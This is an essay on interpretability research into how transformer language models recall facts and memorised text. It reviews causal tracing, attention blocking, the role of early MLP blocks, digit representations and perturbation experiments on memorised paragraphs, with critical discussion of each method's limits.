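Meng and colleagues used their modified trace to check whether vectors at the last subject token still needed processing by the blocks above. The trace holds the MLP outputs at the restored position to their corrupted values. Under this constraint, restoring a vector lost its effect in the lowest layers but worked almost as well as before in the higher layers. They found no such change across the layers when they held the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead.

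Based on its causal tracing results, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that each MLP block in the middle layers takes in a representation of the subject and adds memorised properties of it to the residual stream. Attention in the upper layers then copies the accumulated properties to the final position. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any given fact. It goes on to test this hypothesis about the weights by editing them.

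The cut-off experiment has a weakness, because a block held to its corrupted output still adds information about a garbled subject to the residual stream. A vector restored after layer 3 has 44 such blocks above it, while one restored after layer 30 has only 17. Restoring a vector at a low layer would therefore probably lose some of its effect even if the blocks retrieved no facts. The attention version of the experiment has the same imbalance but did not produce the same pattern, so interference probably does not explain the whole result.

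### How the answer reaches the final position

In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the subject's last token, "Music", comes before the relation, the words that specify what to say about the subject. The model's state at "Music" therefore cannot depend on whether the prompt is about the owner, the founder or the headquarters. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) investigates how the model still produces "Apple". It uses 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly.

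"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" describes three steps in factual recall. First, the early MLP blocks add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the final position. Finally, attention heads at the final position use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

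To see when information reaches the final position, they blocked attention to selected tokens. If $s_c$ is the score that a head at the final position gives to position *c*, and $M_c$ is a mask that is normally zero, the weight on that position is

$$\alpha_c = \frac{\exp(s_c + M_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{c'} + M_{c'})}$$

Setting $M_c$ to minus infinity reduces the weight to zero, so the head takes nothing from that position, and the remaining weights rise to add up to 1. Geva and colleagues did this for every head in a window of nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, and moved the window up through the model. They used windows because information blocked in one layer could already have passed in an earlier one, and they acknowledge that some could still leak through.

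Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent in both models. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which contain the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this drop occurred in earlier layers. The relation had its effect before the subject whichever of them the prompt named first. Causal tracing alone could not have established this order, because it tests which states can restore the answer but does not track how their contents travel.

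To examine the enrichment step, Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the unembedding matrix, as the model does at the final position, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. After layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They measured the share of tokens in each list that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent when they used the average embedding of the subject's tokens. The unembedding gives a rough picture of what a vector contains, especially in the early layers, but Geva and colleagues doubt that this alone could explain such a clear rise.

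They then zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention blocks at the last subject token. Removing early MLP outputs cut the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88 per cent on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent. This experiment places the enrichment in lower layers than those where Meng and colleagues' trace peaks. The two results are compatible if the blocks add attributes gradually, because the residual stream keeps what earlier blocks wrote.

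To study extraction, Geva and colleagues put each attention block's output at the final position through the unembedding by itself and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block gave the answer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP outputs. The attention figure fell to 30.2 per cent when they blocked attention to the subject. It fell to 31.5 per cent when they blocked attention to every token outside the subject, or to 42.1 per cent if the final position could still attend to itself. When the final position could attend only to itself and the subject's last token, the figure was 44.4 per cent. Those two positions evidently supply much of what extraction needs, but not all.

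Extraction also depends on the enrichment. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's vectors entering the upper attention blocks with those from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Replacing the other tokens' vectors in the same way had a weaker effect, which suggests that those vectors were ready for use much earlier.

A broader study, *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025), supports this division of labour at the final position. Variengien and Winsor patched that position's vector in 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B. In one task, the model reads a story and answers a question about it. They took the vector from a prompt that asks for the city and put it into a run on a different story with a different question. In Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 13 changed nothing, and patching after layer 27 mostly produced the city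 from the first story. When they patched around layer 16, the model named the city in the second story, so the vector contained the question but not yet the answer. The same effect appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task. However, most of the tasks ask for information from the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about facts stored in the weights.

### Newer models

The early MLP site has held up in several newer model families, with Qwen as a partial exception. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) traced 100 correctly completed facts in each of 17 models. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token generally had the largest effect. Qwen models also showed a strong effect from early attention blocks. DeepSeek models behaved like the models they were built on, either Qwen or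 Llama.

Choe and colleagues then used Meng and colleagues' method to cut off the layers where the effect was most concentrated. The table shows the share of the indirect effect that disappeared.

| Model | Layers | Attention cut off | MLP cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | −0.14% | 83.60% |

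In the two Qwen-based models, restoring attention greatly improved factual recall, but cutting it off barely reduced recall. Choe and colleagues attribute this to attention offering alternative paths when one is blocked. They therefore used a cruder intervention, setting the outputs of five consecutive blocks at the last subject token to zero, and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens related to the subject. Removing early attention this way substantially lowered the count in the two Qwen-based models. They conclude that Qwen stores a substantial part of its factual associations in early attention blocks.

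That conclusion is stronger than the experiments justify. Attention has to combine the parts of a name before an MLP block can recognise the whole, so removing attention would impair recall even if every fact were stored in the MLP weights. The test also does not separate the model families cleanly. Removing early attention clearly reduced recall in Llama 3.2 3B too, although causal tracing had pointed to that model's MLP blocks, and the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen were inconsistent.

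More recent evidence comes from masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. Unlike the models discussed so far, they let each token attend to tokens both before and after it. In GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject is the first position that can attend to the whole name, so it is an obvious place for the model to retrieve facts about the subject. A diffusion model could retrieve them at any token of the name, or at a later masked position.

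Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two masked diffusion models with autoregressive models of the same depth: LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B (32 layers each), and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers each). They added noise to the subject as Meng and colleagues had done, placed eight masks after the prompt, and measured the probability of the right answer at the first mask. All four models showed an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP blocks of the early to middle layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. In Qwen and Dream, early attention also contributed to the early site, which fits Choe and colleagues' traces, but it contributed less than the MLP blocks.

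The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. Llama gave its answers higher probabilities than LLaDA did, so Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. Among facts with a clean probability of at least 0.9, peak recovery was 0.86 in Llama compared with 0.49 in LLaDA, and 0.93 in Qwen compared with 0.67 in Dream. The gap was wider for facts with lower clean probabilities. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models share the location but spread recall over more layers and positions.

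They also ran the opposite test, setting ten neighbouring MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in an otherwise clean run. The layers where this did the most damage closely matched those where restoration helped most, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. Both models therefore use the early site for recall in clean runs, and restoring clean information there is also enough to repair a damaged run.

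The two kinds of model may agree partly because Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, and its early site is weaker than Dream's. Park and Jo tested three further pairs, but two of those diffusion models also began as conventional models and the third is a later version of LLaDA. Five of the six models in these pairs had their strongest early effect at the last subject token. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, adapted from GPT-2 Medium, where the effect peaked at the first subject token.

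### Processing a subject and storing a fact

A model may process the subject at the early site but store the fact elsewhere. After attention gathers a name at its last token, and before later attention carries it onwards, restoring that token's vector alone should bring back much of the answer, even if the weights that link the Space Needle to Seattle are in the upper layers. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) gives this reading some support by tracing the relation instead of the subject and placing it in the fifth MLP layer. The site may depend on which part of the fact the experimenter traces.

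Descriptions of causal tracing often blur the difference between where a fact is stored and what is sufficient to retrieve it. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) introduces the method as a way to identify where a network stores facts, but later describes it as finding which parts of a representation are sufficient to retrieve the right output. The procedure supports only the second description. Park and Jo make a similarly limited claim, that their trace locates where a model processes information about the subject while producing its prediction.

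The vector at the early site appears to gain information that the name itself does not contain. Geva and colleagues' enrichment experiments suggest this, and a narrower study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team provides more direct evidence. The team gave Pythia 2.8B the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, all of whom the model could match to the right sport. Most surnames do not reveal a sport, so the model has to combine the parts of the name and then look up the person.

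The team found one attention head in layer 16 that reads the sport from the last token of the name. They combined its weights with the unembedding to make a linear test for the three sports. When this test replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, it still identified 98 per cent of the sports correctly. When applied to earlier layers, it did poorly at the start of layer 2 but reached about 90 per cent by layer 6. The team derived the test from the model's own weights rather than training it on the athletes, which might have let it learn some of their sports itself.

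The sport was also fairly easy to read when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the model retrieves it even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 upwards with their averages did little harm. With both simplifications, the test was still 85 per cent accurate at layer 6, after five MLP blocks had processed the combined name. Those blocks must therefore supply much of the link between athlete and sport. The study covers one type of fact in one model, and the team only conjectures that similar mechanisms recall other types.

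For facts in general, the later layers may also store part of the association. In Geva and colleagues' experiments, when attention extracted the right answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so the early layers had ranked it above most tokens but well short of first. In 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head, taken on their own, also linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were in 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The vector at the early site can therefore be essential to recall even if the weights of much later layers store part of the association.

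## Digits of pi and other short memorised strings

AIhub's *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* (2021) lists the first 800 digits of pi among the texts that GPT-2 reproduced, along with entire software licences and passages from the Bible. 800 correct digits are too many to be lucky guesses, but the output doesn't show which layers are involved.

An informally published 2022 experiment used causal tracing to compare short memorised strings with facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The experimenter wrote most of the code from scratch and reproduced some of Meng and colleagues' plots with it, but was only reasonably confident that the code was correct.

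### About 40 prompts in three groups

GPT-2 XL completes ".co." with "uk", and restoring the state at the final position of that prompt started to help at a much lower layer than it did for facts. Recovery at the damaged position also fell quite sharply, just as recovery at the final position rose. To test whether this pattern in individual traces was general, the experimenter wrote about 40 prompts in three groups. The table gives examples and the transition layers, where the effect of restoring a state shifts from the damaged position to the final one.

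| Group | Examples, including the completion | Transition layers (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-English strings | ".co.uk", "TCP/IP", "3.1415926535" | About 7 to 13 |
| Stock English phrases | "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", "Make America Great Again" | About 15 to 22 |
| Facts | "The capital city of Wales is called Cardiff", "Elon Musk was born in South Africa" | About 25 to 35 |

The examples include the text that the model had to supply. For pi, that text is the end of "3.1415926535", not the 8979 that follows it.

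The groups differ in how much the meaning of the tokens helps the model predict the continuation. Meaning hardly helps with the non-English strings. It may help a little with a stock phrase, since "free" and "encyclopedia" also appear together in other contexts. It should help a great deal with the facts, and the exact sentence should be rare enough that the model is unlikely to be reciting it. The experimenter used web searches to estimate roughly how common each string was. A good regurgitation prompt had many exact matches, most of which continued in the expected way.

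Several other constraints made the traces comparable:

- GPT-2 XL's top prediction for the clean prompt had to be correct, since otherwise there would be no successful recall to disrupt.
- Only one token received noise, so that all the missing information came from a single position. This favoured facts with one-token subjects. Where the subject was longer, the experimenter added noise only to its last token.
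- The first token never received noise. Restoring it therefore changed nothing, so the first position showed how the model performed with the noise and no help.
- The last token never received noise either. If it had, the damaged position and the final position would have been the same, with no transfer between them to observe.

There are few prompts because these requirements made them slow to write. Facts were the hardest, because they had to be easy for GPT-2 XL without being common sentences. The risk of recitation seemed small, since the model could not reliably recite the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody". The experimenter concluded from this that GPT-2 XL reliably repeats only very common text. That may be too strong, because AIhub describes GPT-2 reproducing personal information about a man whose details turned up on only six pages in an internet search.

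### Noise and averaging

The experimenter restored the residual stream vector going into each layer, one position at a time, and measured the probability of the correct token. Prompts of different lengths do not line up token by token, so the averaged traces show only the damaged position and the final one. They rescaled each prompt's probabilities in the same way as recovery, which kept the prompts with the largest changes in probability from dominating the averages.

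The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.1 in the original work on facts. The experimenter chose this level because many prompts were so easy that weaker noise did too little damage. Traces at 0.3 and 1 looked the same. At 0.1, restoring some states made the right token less likely than in the corrupted run, which distorted the rescaling and made the traces for the affected groups look quite different.

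The transition layers are therefore stable across a threefold range of noise, but the weakest noise in that range is still about three times the original strength. Strong noise also tends to make traces look sharper and more even, because it widens the gap between the corrupted and clean probabilities. This may partly explain the sharp handover in the ".co." trace.

### What an early transition means

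The experimenter's explanation is that GPT-2 XL builds up the meaning of a token over many layers. Attention at the final position can pick up simple information early, but it can pick up a semantic association only after earlier layers have produced it. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of facts, in which early MLP blocks enrich the subject before attention extracts an attribute. The layers for facts also match those where Meng and colleagues found a large attention effect at the final token.

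The model may store the string in a higher layer even when the transition is early. The final position may receive only the identity of "159" around layer 10, before a higher layer looks up what follows.

The figures also don't show how GPT-2 XL handles pi in particular. Pi was one prompt in a small group of assorted strings, and it was the group's average that changed over in layers 7 to 13. The digits could have changed over earlier or later than "TCP/IP" without moving the average much.

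Averages of this kind can hide large differences. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues showed this with factual prompts in the same model, GPT-2 XL, in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024). They separated cases where the model had probably memorised a fact from cases where it used a shortcut, such as inferring a nationality from a name, and cases where it was guessing. Only the memorised facts produced a clear peak in the middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject. When they averaged the results for 1,000 prompts (330 memorised facts, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses), the peak reappeared, although about two thirds of the prompts belonged to groups that did not show it on their own.

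### Attention from the final token

The transition layers suggest when attention carries information to the final position. To check this, the experimenter looked at where the final token attended in clean runs. The experimenter expected it to attend mostly to the token that had received noise in the traces, and to do so earlier for regurgitation prompts than for facts.

The most obvious pattern in the results was that, whatever the prompt, most of the final token's attention went to the first token from about layer 8 upwards. Attention was spread much more evenly in roughly the first eight layers and at the very end of the model. An earlier study of the 12-layer GPT-2 small found that an average of 57 per cent of attention went to the first token, apparently as a default when no other token is relevant to the head.

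Short prompts might exaggerate the effect, because GPT-2 was trained on much longer texts, and heads that normally attend to distant tokens may have no others to attend to. The experimenter took forty 800-token samples from each of two newly translated books. Attention to the first token fell considerably over the first 50 tokens, but still averaged at least about 0.25 after 512 tokens.

The expected pattern was weak and visible only on a logarithmic scale. Attention to the relevant token was slightly higher for facts in the later layers. Some individual heads showed much clearer differences, with more spikes for facts around layer 30 and above. The two kinds of regurgitation prompt were harder to tell apart.

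This gives the traces some support from runs without noise, but the support is limited, since a high attention weight does not prove that the model uses what the head copies, and an important head may need only a small weight. The experimenter also saw little sign of information reaching the final position much before layer 8. If the first eight layers do some general processing that every prompt needs, the non-English strings may have changed over about as early as GPT-2 XL allows.

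### Could something else explain the difference?

#### Easier prompts

Regurgitation prompts tend to be easier for GPT-2 XL than factual prompts, so the experiment may have compared easy prompts with hard ones. The experimenter recognised this problem but found it difficult to separate regurgitation from easiness, because a string that the model repeats by rote is almost by definition easy.

Measuring probability makes the problem worse. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and noise lowers the logit difference from 6 to −4 for an easy prompt and from 1 to −4 for a hard one. If restoring a state closes 70 per cent of the logit gap in each case, recovery measured by probability is 0.95 for the easy prompt and 0.50 for the hard one. The final position of an easy prompt would therefore seem to become useful at a lower layer than that of a hard one, even if information reached both at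 the same rate.

However, the same distortion applies at the damaged position, where it would make restoration seem to help for longer. Easy prompts should then show two broad, overlapping regions, without the whole transition moving down. The choice of metric alone does not explain why restoring the damaged token also stopped helping early in the non-English strings. The averaged trace for facts was less symmetrical, and the experimenter suggested that the prompts' difficulty might be one reason.

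The Eiffel Tower prompt is a counterexample among the facts. GPT-2 XL is very confident of "Paris" after it, yet restoring the final position helped only from around layer 30, so an easy fact can evidently have a late transition. One prompt is not conclusive, though, and Saynova and colleagues found that their results still depended on whether the predictions had high or low probabilities, even within groups already sorted by type. They could not say whether their test of confidence was too crude or the model really behaves differently when it assigns a high probability.

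#### Distance and intermediate tokens

Factual prompts usually have more tokens after the damaged token than short memorised strings do. "The capital city of Wales is called" has two words after "Wales", whereas in a string such as ".co." the damaged token can be right next to the final one. The experimenter checked some prompts and found that distance had little or no effect, which makes it a less likely explanation than difficulty, though the check was not systematic.

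The experimenter suggested another possible reason for the uneven trace for facts. The information may move from the damaged position to a token in between before it reaches the final token. Restoring the damaged position would then stop helping before restoring the final position began to help. The averaged plots leave out the intermediate positions, so they would show a gap between the two effects.

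Restoring one state at a time can also underestimate the effect of a route that runs through several tokens. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines patched runs in which the experimenter can replace states at several positions and layers at once. If factual retrieval is as distributed as its title states, a single range of transition layers is too simple a description of it. A short string with no tokens in between has fewer such routes.

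#### Effects of the noise

The early layers receive the noised embeddings most directly, so noise may disrupt them most. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 small, in the task with John and Mary. One head in the first layer normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred twice. With noise on the second occurrence, the head largely stopped attending to the first, and it wrongly appeared in the trace to work against the right answer. Swapping the name instead of adding noise did not produce this error.

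Noise might also make a transition appear too early. If the experimenter restores the damaged position at layer 12, the final token has already attended to the noised vector in all the layers below, and the restoration does not undo that. The first eight layers of GPT-2 XL spread their attention fairly evenly, so each token gets a larger share in a short prompt than in a long one. The final token of a short string could therefore pick up more of the noise early, which would reduce the benefit of restoring the damaged token later. Nobody has measured this effect here. The similar traces at noise levels of 0.3 and 1 suggest it is not large, but repeating the experiment with swapped tokens would be a better test.

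#### Few prompts

The three groups average about 13 prompts each, for a total of about 40. The experimenter wrote the prompts by hand after noticing the pattern in other examples, and different strings might have given different ranges. The gap between the non-English strings and the facts is more than ten layers, which is wide enough that it probably reflects something real about these prompts. The boundaries of the ranges are less reliable, as is the smaller gap between the non-English strings and the stock phrases. The experimenter did not think the traces alone were enough to show that semantic content causes the difference.

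### Memorised idioms

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, studied a much larger set of memorised phrases by other methods. Idioms such as "play it by ear" make good tests because their literal meaning gives no reason to expect the last word. Each prompt had to have only one correct completion, and predicting it had to require the whole prompt. "It's raining cats and" fails because a model could produce "dogs" from its association with "cats" alone.

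They removed idioms of fewer than four words, idioms whose last word was too close in meaning to another word, and idioms whose ending most of four language models could predict from only part of the prompt. This left 814 idioms. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model under study correctly predicted its last word, or the first token of that word if it had several. GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) had memorised 364 of the idioms, and GPT-2 Large (36 layers) had memorised 392. The 12- and 24-layer versions of BERT, which fills in masked words, had memorised 230 and 305.

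Haviv and colleagues left the prompts intact. They applied the unembedding to the final position's vector after each layer and recorded the rank and probability of the token the model eventually predicted. In GPT-2 Medium, the average rank started at about 6,000 for memorised idioms and about 3,000 for others. In GPT-2 Large, the average rank for memorised idioms was near the top by layer 20, but the probability was still below 0.1 and rose steeply over the remaining layers.

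They call these two phases candidate promotion and confidence boosting. For memorised idioms, the final probability averaged above 0.6 in all four models. For unmemorised idioms and short pieces of Wikipedia text, it was about 0.2, and the two phases were less distinct.

#### Disabling parts of the MLP blocks

To test the role of the early layers, Haviv and colleagues took 100 idioms that GPT-2 Medium had memorised and set neurons to zero in up to three neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. Each block has 4,096 neurons. In one version they zeroed the ten that contributed most, and in the other they zeroed all but those ten.

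With the second version, the number of changed predictions fell steeply over the first ten layers and much more slowly after that. Disabling neurons in layers 2 to 4 lowered the correct word's rank by 60 places on average. From layer 11 upwards, the correct word generally remained the top prediction, but the same intervention could still reduce its probability by up to 33 per cent. The early layers evidently matter for which word ranks first, while the later ones mostly affect how much probability it receives.

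The first layer stood out because disabling all but its ten strongest neurons changed every prediction. Haviv and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer is especially critical for memorised text. Zhang and Nanda point to a more general explanation, that the first MLP block strongly affects GPT-2's output in any task. The same doubt applies less strongly to the other early layers. Haviv and colleagues intervened only on memorised idioms, so the experiment does not show that early damage harms memorised text more than ordinary text. Damage to a lower layer can also disturb more of the layers that follow.

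The average rank also does not show some of the variation between idioms. Haviv and colleagues sorted GPT-2 Medium's memorised idioms into seven clusters, and 55 per cent fell into one whose rank was already low at the start, so candidate promotion could lower it little further. All seven clusters still showed the rise in confidence.

The profile across layers was also not much better than the output alone at identifying memorised idioms. For GPT-2 Medium, a simple classifier was right 84.6 per cent of the time when given the probability at every layer and 79.5 per cent when given only the last. For GPT-2 Large, the figures were 84.0 and 83.3 per cent. Much of the difference between memorised and other idioms is therefore a difference in confidence, which also complicates the comparison between regurgitated strings and facts.

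#### Comparison with the causal traces

Haviv and colleagues repeated the analysis of rank and probability for facts in GPT-2 Medium and again found two phases. The right answer moved near the top of the model's ranking by layer 16, and its probability then rose rapidly. That probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers, probably because many of the factual prompts had several acceptable continuations. For 82 of the 100 prompts they inspected, at least two of the model's five most likely tokens were correct.

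Their results are compatible with the difference between facts and strings in GPT-2 XL. They tracked how the prediction formed at the final position, whereas the causal traces show when that position received information about an earlier token. The model could build up its predictions for two prompts in the same two phases even if the information arrived at different layers.

The studies agree that the lower and middle layers matter for short memorised phrases, but they corroborate each other only loosely. In GPT-2 XL, the stock phrases changed over about 31 to 46 per cent of the way up the model. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling MLP neurons did most of its damage in the lowest 42 per cent of the layers. Haviv and colleagues conclude that models store and retrieve memorised information in the early layers. Their experiment is evidence that early processing is necessary, but that processing could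 include recognising the phrase as well as recalling its ending.

### How models represent digits

Tracing pi alone would require many prompts and a sensible way to swap one chunk of digits for another, to avoid the problems with noise. Which replacement to use depends on which changes to the digits are small for the model. Studies of arithmetic give some guidance, although they do not involve memorised sequences.

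Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B's wrong answers to addition problems are close to the correct answer in their digits, but not necessarily in value. When several numbers added up to 833, its typical mistakes were more like 633 or 823 than 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit.

They explain this by the way the model represents a number. They trained probes, simple mathematical readouts of the residual stream, to map each digit *t* to a point on a circle:

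$$\mathrm{circle}_{10}(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

Each digit of a number has its own circle, so 159 corresponds to a 1, a 5 and a 9 on three separate circles. The 91 per cent success rate mentioned earlier was for base 10. It fell to 67 per cent in base 5 and to no more than 16 per cent in the other bases tested. Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers, gave similar results even though, unlike Llama 3, it has a separate token for every digit.

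On such a circle, 9 and 0 are neighbours. Adjacent digits are about 0.62 apart, and digits that differ by five are 2 apart, the greatest possible distance. If GPT-2 XL used a similar representation, replacing "159" with "158" or "150" would be a small change, while replacing it with "604" would move every digit to the opposite side of its circle. The numerical difference would be a poor guide to the size of the change, since 159 and 150 differ by nine but their last digits are neighbours.

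That is an inference from other models, since Levy and Geva did not study GPT-2. They also tested whole numbers on their own, not digits after a decimal point. The evidence that models use these circles is also incomplete. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle usually failed to give exactly the intended number, although a method that treated numbers as points along a line did even worse, succeeding less than 1 per cent of the time.

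In a model with single-digit tokens, a swap can be more precise. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) describes patching at layer 8 of Mistral 7B while the model added 5678 and 1234. Replacing the state at the 8 in 5678 with the state at the last 9 in 9999 had the same effect as changing the first number to 5679. A probe could read the value 9999 from the replacement state, but the model used only the last digit. Patching the last digit in the early layers had a larger effect than expected, for reasons that remain unclear.

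Reciting pi may work differently, because the next digit depends on the model's place in the sequence. The digit 9 appears many times in pi, so the model has to combine it with earlier digits to find its place. If the hidden state at a 9 already contains information about those earlier digits, restoring it could recover information about the whole opening. If later layers collect the digits separately, restoring that state would recover only the 9.

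For GPT-2 XL, a replacement for "159" should also be a single token and should not turn the prompt into another well-known number. Replacements both near to and far from "159" on the digit circles would be worth trying. If "158" and "604" disrupted recall equally, the model would probably be treating "159" as an arbitrary symbol. If "158" disrupted recall much less, recall would seem to depend on the digits within the token, and a trace using such a small change might underestimate the altered position's contribution.

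## Changing one early token in a memorised paragraph

Reciting a memorised paragraph requires dozens of correct tokens in a row, whereas a short string such as the opening of pi tests a single prediction. An experimenter can therefore change one word of the prompt and see how much of the output departs from the memorised text. Stoehr and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers, and then looked for the components responsible for the memorised output.

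### The paragraphs

They chose the smallest model in the GPT-Neo family because its individual weights are easier to inspect, and it still reproduces much of its training data. They started from a published sample of 100-token passages from the Pile, with counts of how often each occurs there. They removed passages with words that were disproportionately common in the sample, such as "license" and "copyright". They also removed passages in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, since these consisted mostly of white space. This left the 13,450 paragraphs described earlier, 442 of them memorised and 12,422 non-memorised. The most frequent paragraph occurs 40,382 times in the Pile.

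These filters left a lot of boilerplate. The five memorised examples that Stoehr and colleagues print are two newsletter sign-up forms, a trademark notice from Major League Baseball and two pieces of code for navigation bars. Their findings may therefore apply mainly to text that many web pages repeat, and less to a novel or a poem.

### Replacing each token in turn

Stoehr and colleagues replaced one of the 50 prompt tokens with a random token from the vocabulary, let the model generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding, and recorded how far exact match fell. They repeated this for each position in the prompt, changing only one token at a time.

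The main example is a sign-up form for a newsletter about Washington politics, which includes the instruction "enter a valid email address". Replacing "email" in this instruction lowered exact match from 50 to 5, although the word is about 20 tokens before the continuation. The prompt also ends with "via email from", so the model still had a cue that the text was about email. The change seems to have disrupted recall of the exact wording, not just knowledge of the topic.

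The model had also memorised this paragraph less firmly than the other four printed in the paper. Its average loss on the continuation was 1.074, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 34 per cent for each correct token. For the other four, the losses were 0.259 to 0.426, corresponding to probabilities between 65 and 77 per cent. This paragraph is the most striking example of damage from changing one word, so the example may overstate what happens to a firmly memorised passage.

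Replacing one prompt token lowered exact match by an average of 12.19 tokens across 50 memorised paragraphs and all prompt positions, compared with 33.12 tokens across 50 non-memorised paragraphs. Tokens closer to the continuation generally had more effect. Non-memorised paragraphs match the training text for at most 10 tokens, so a drop of 33 is possible only if exact match is measured against the model's own continuation of the unchanged prompt.

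Stoehr and colleagues suggest that a non-memorised continuation has many equally likely alternatives and easily switches to one of them. Results from larger models give this some support. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) measured the gap in logits between a model's first and second choices. The gap averaged 7.68 on memorised text and 2.02 on other text in GPT-2 XL, and 8.79 and 2.01 in Pythia 2.8B. With a gap of 7.68, the first choice is about 2,200 times as probable as the second, but with a gap of 2.02 it is only about 7.5 times as probable. A changed prompt therefore has to shift the logits much further to alter a memorised token. However, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not compare memorised text with equally predictable text that the model had not memorised, so the gap may reflect predictability as much as memorisation.

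*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* presents its results from GPT-Neo 125M as contradicting this finding. Corrupting 141 of the model's connections, 0.43 per cent of the total, reduced correct predictions of the memorised token from 97 to 12 per cent. But both results can be true, because they concern different comparisons. The circuit study found that suppressing memorised text is easier than inducing it, whereas Stoehr and colleagues found that memorised text is harder to disturb than other text.

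### Why one error can ruin a continuation

When a model generates freely, each token it produces becomes part of the input for every later token. If the altered prompt causes one wrong token, both the original change and that error affect the next prediction, and any further errors add to the problem. An experimenter can separate the effect of the altered prompt from the effect of these errors by supplying the correct text at every step and measuring only the probability of the next token.

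Exact match makes the effect look larger still, because it stops counting at the first mistake. Suppose each token after a damaged prompt has the same small probability *ε* of being wrong, provided that all the tokens before it were right. The average exact match over 50 tokens is then

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{EM}] = \sum_{j=1}^{50} (1-\varepsilon)^j$$

An error rate of about 1.15 per cent per token gives an average exact match of 38, a drop of 12, and a rate of about 5.2 per cent gives 17, a drop of 33. These are close to the drops Stoehr and colleagues measured in memorised and non-memorised paragraphs. Real error rates vary from token to token, so the formula is only an illustration, but it suggests that a difference of a few percentage points per token would be enough to produce the gap between the two groups.

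The circuit study provides more direct evidence of how much one token matters. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token. One ends with the token from the memorised passage, and the other with a different token that the model gave a higher probability at that point. On passages from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, the model's top prediction for the next token was the memorised one in 90.48 per cent of cases after the memorised token and 5.24 per cent after the substitute. On computer code from GitHub, the figures were 77.59 and 9.87 per cent.

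Ordinary grammar explains part of this fall. One memorised biography describes a Pakistani field hockey player. If the model writes "politician" where the passage has "field", then "hockey" no longer makes sense as the next word, whatever the model has memorised. The pairs also come from points where the model was close to diverging from the memorised text, so they show the effect only where recall is fragile.

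A model reciting a memorised passage attends to the passage itself as well as to the prompt. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares a model trained only to predict text from left to right with one also trained to fill gaps. Both attended mainly to the text before the memorised span, but the left-to-right model gave relatively more attention to earlier tokens within the span. In free generation, those tokens may contain the model's own mistakes.

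Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that errors built up in a similar way when they disabled 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads. On memorised text, the average gap in score between the two top-ranked next tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86, and the number of passages that the model continued correctly for 50 tokens fell from 4,800 to 1,103. They think a modest loss of confidence at each step could make the model depart from the memorised text at some point in most passages, though they describe their evidence as correlational.

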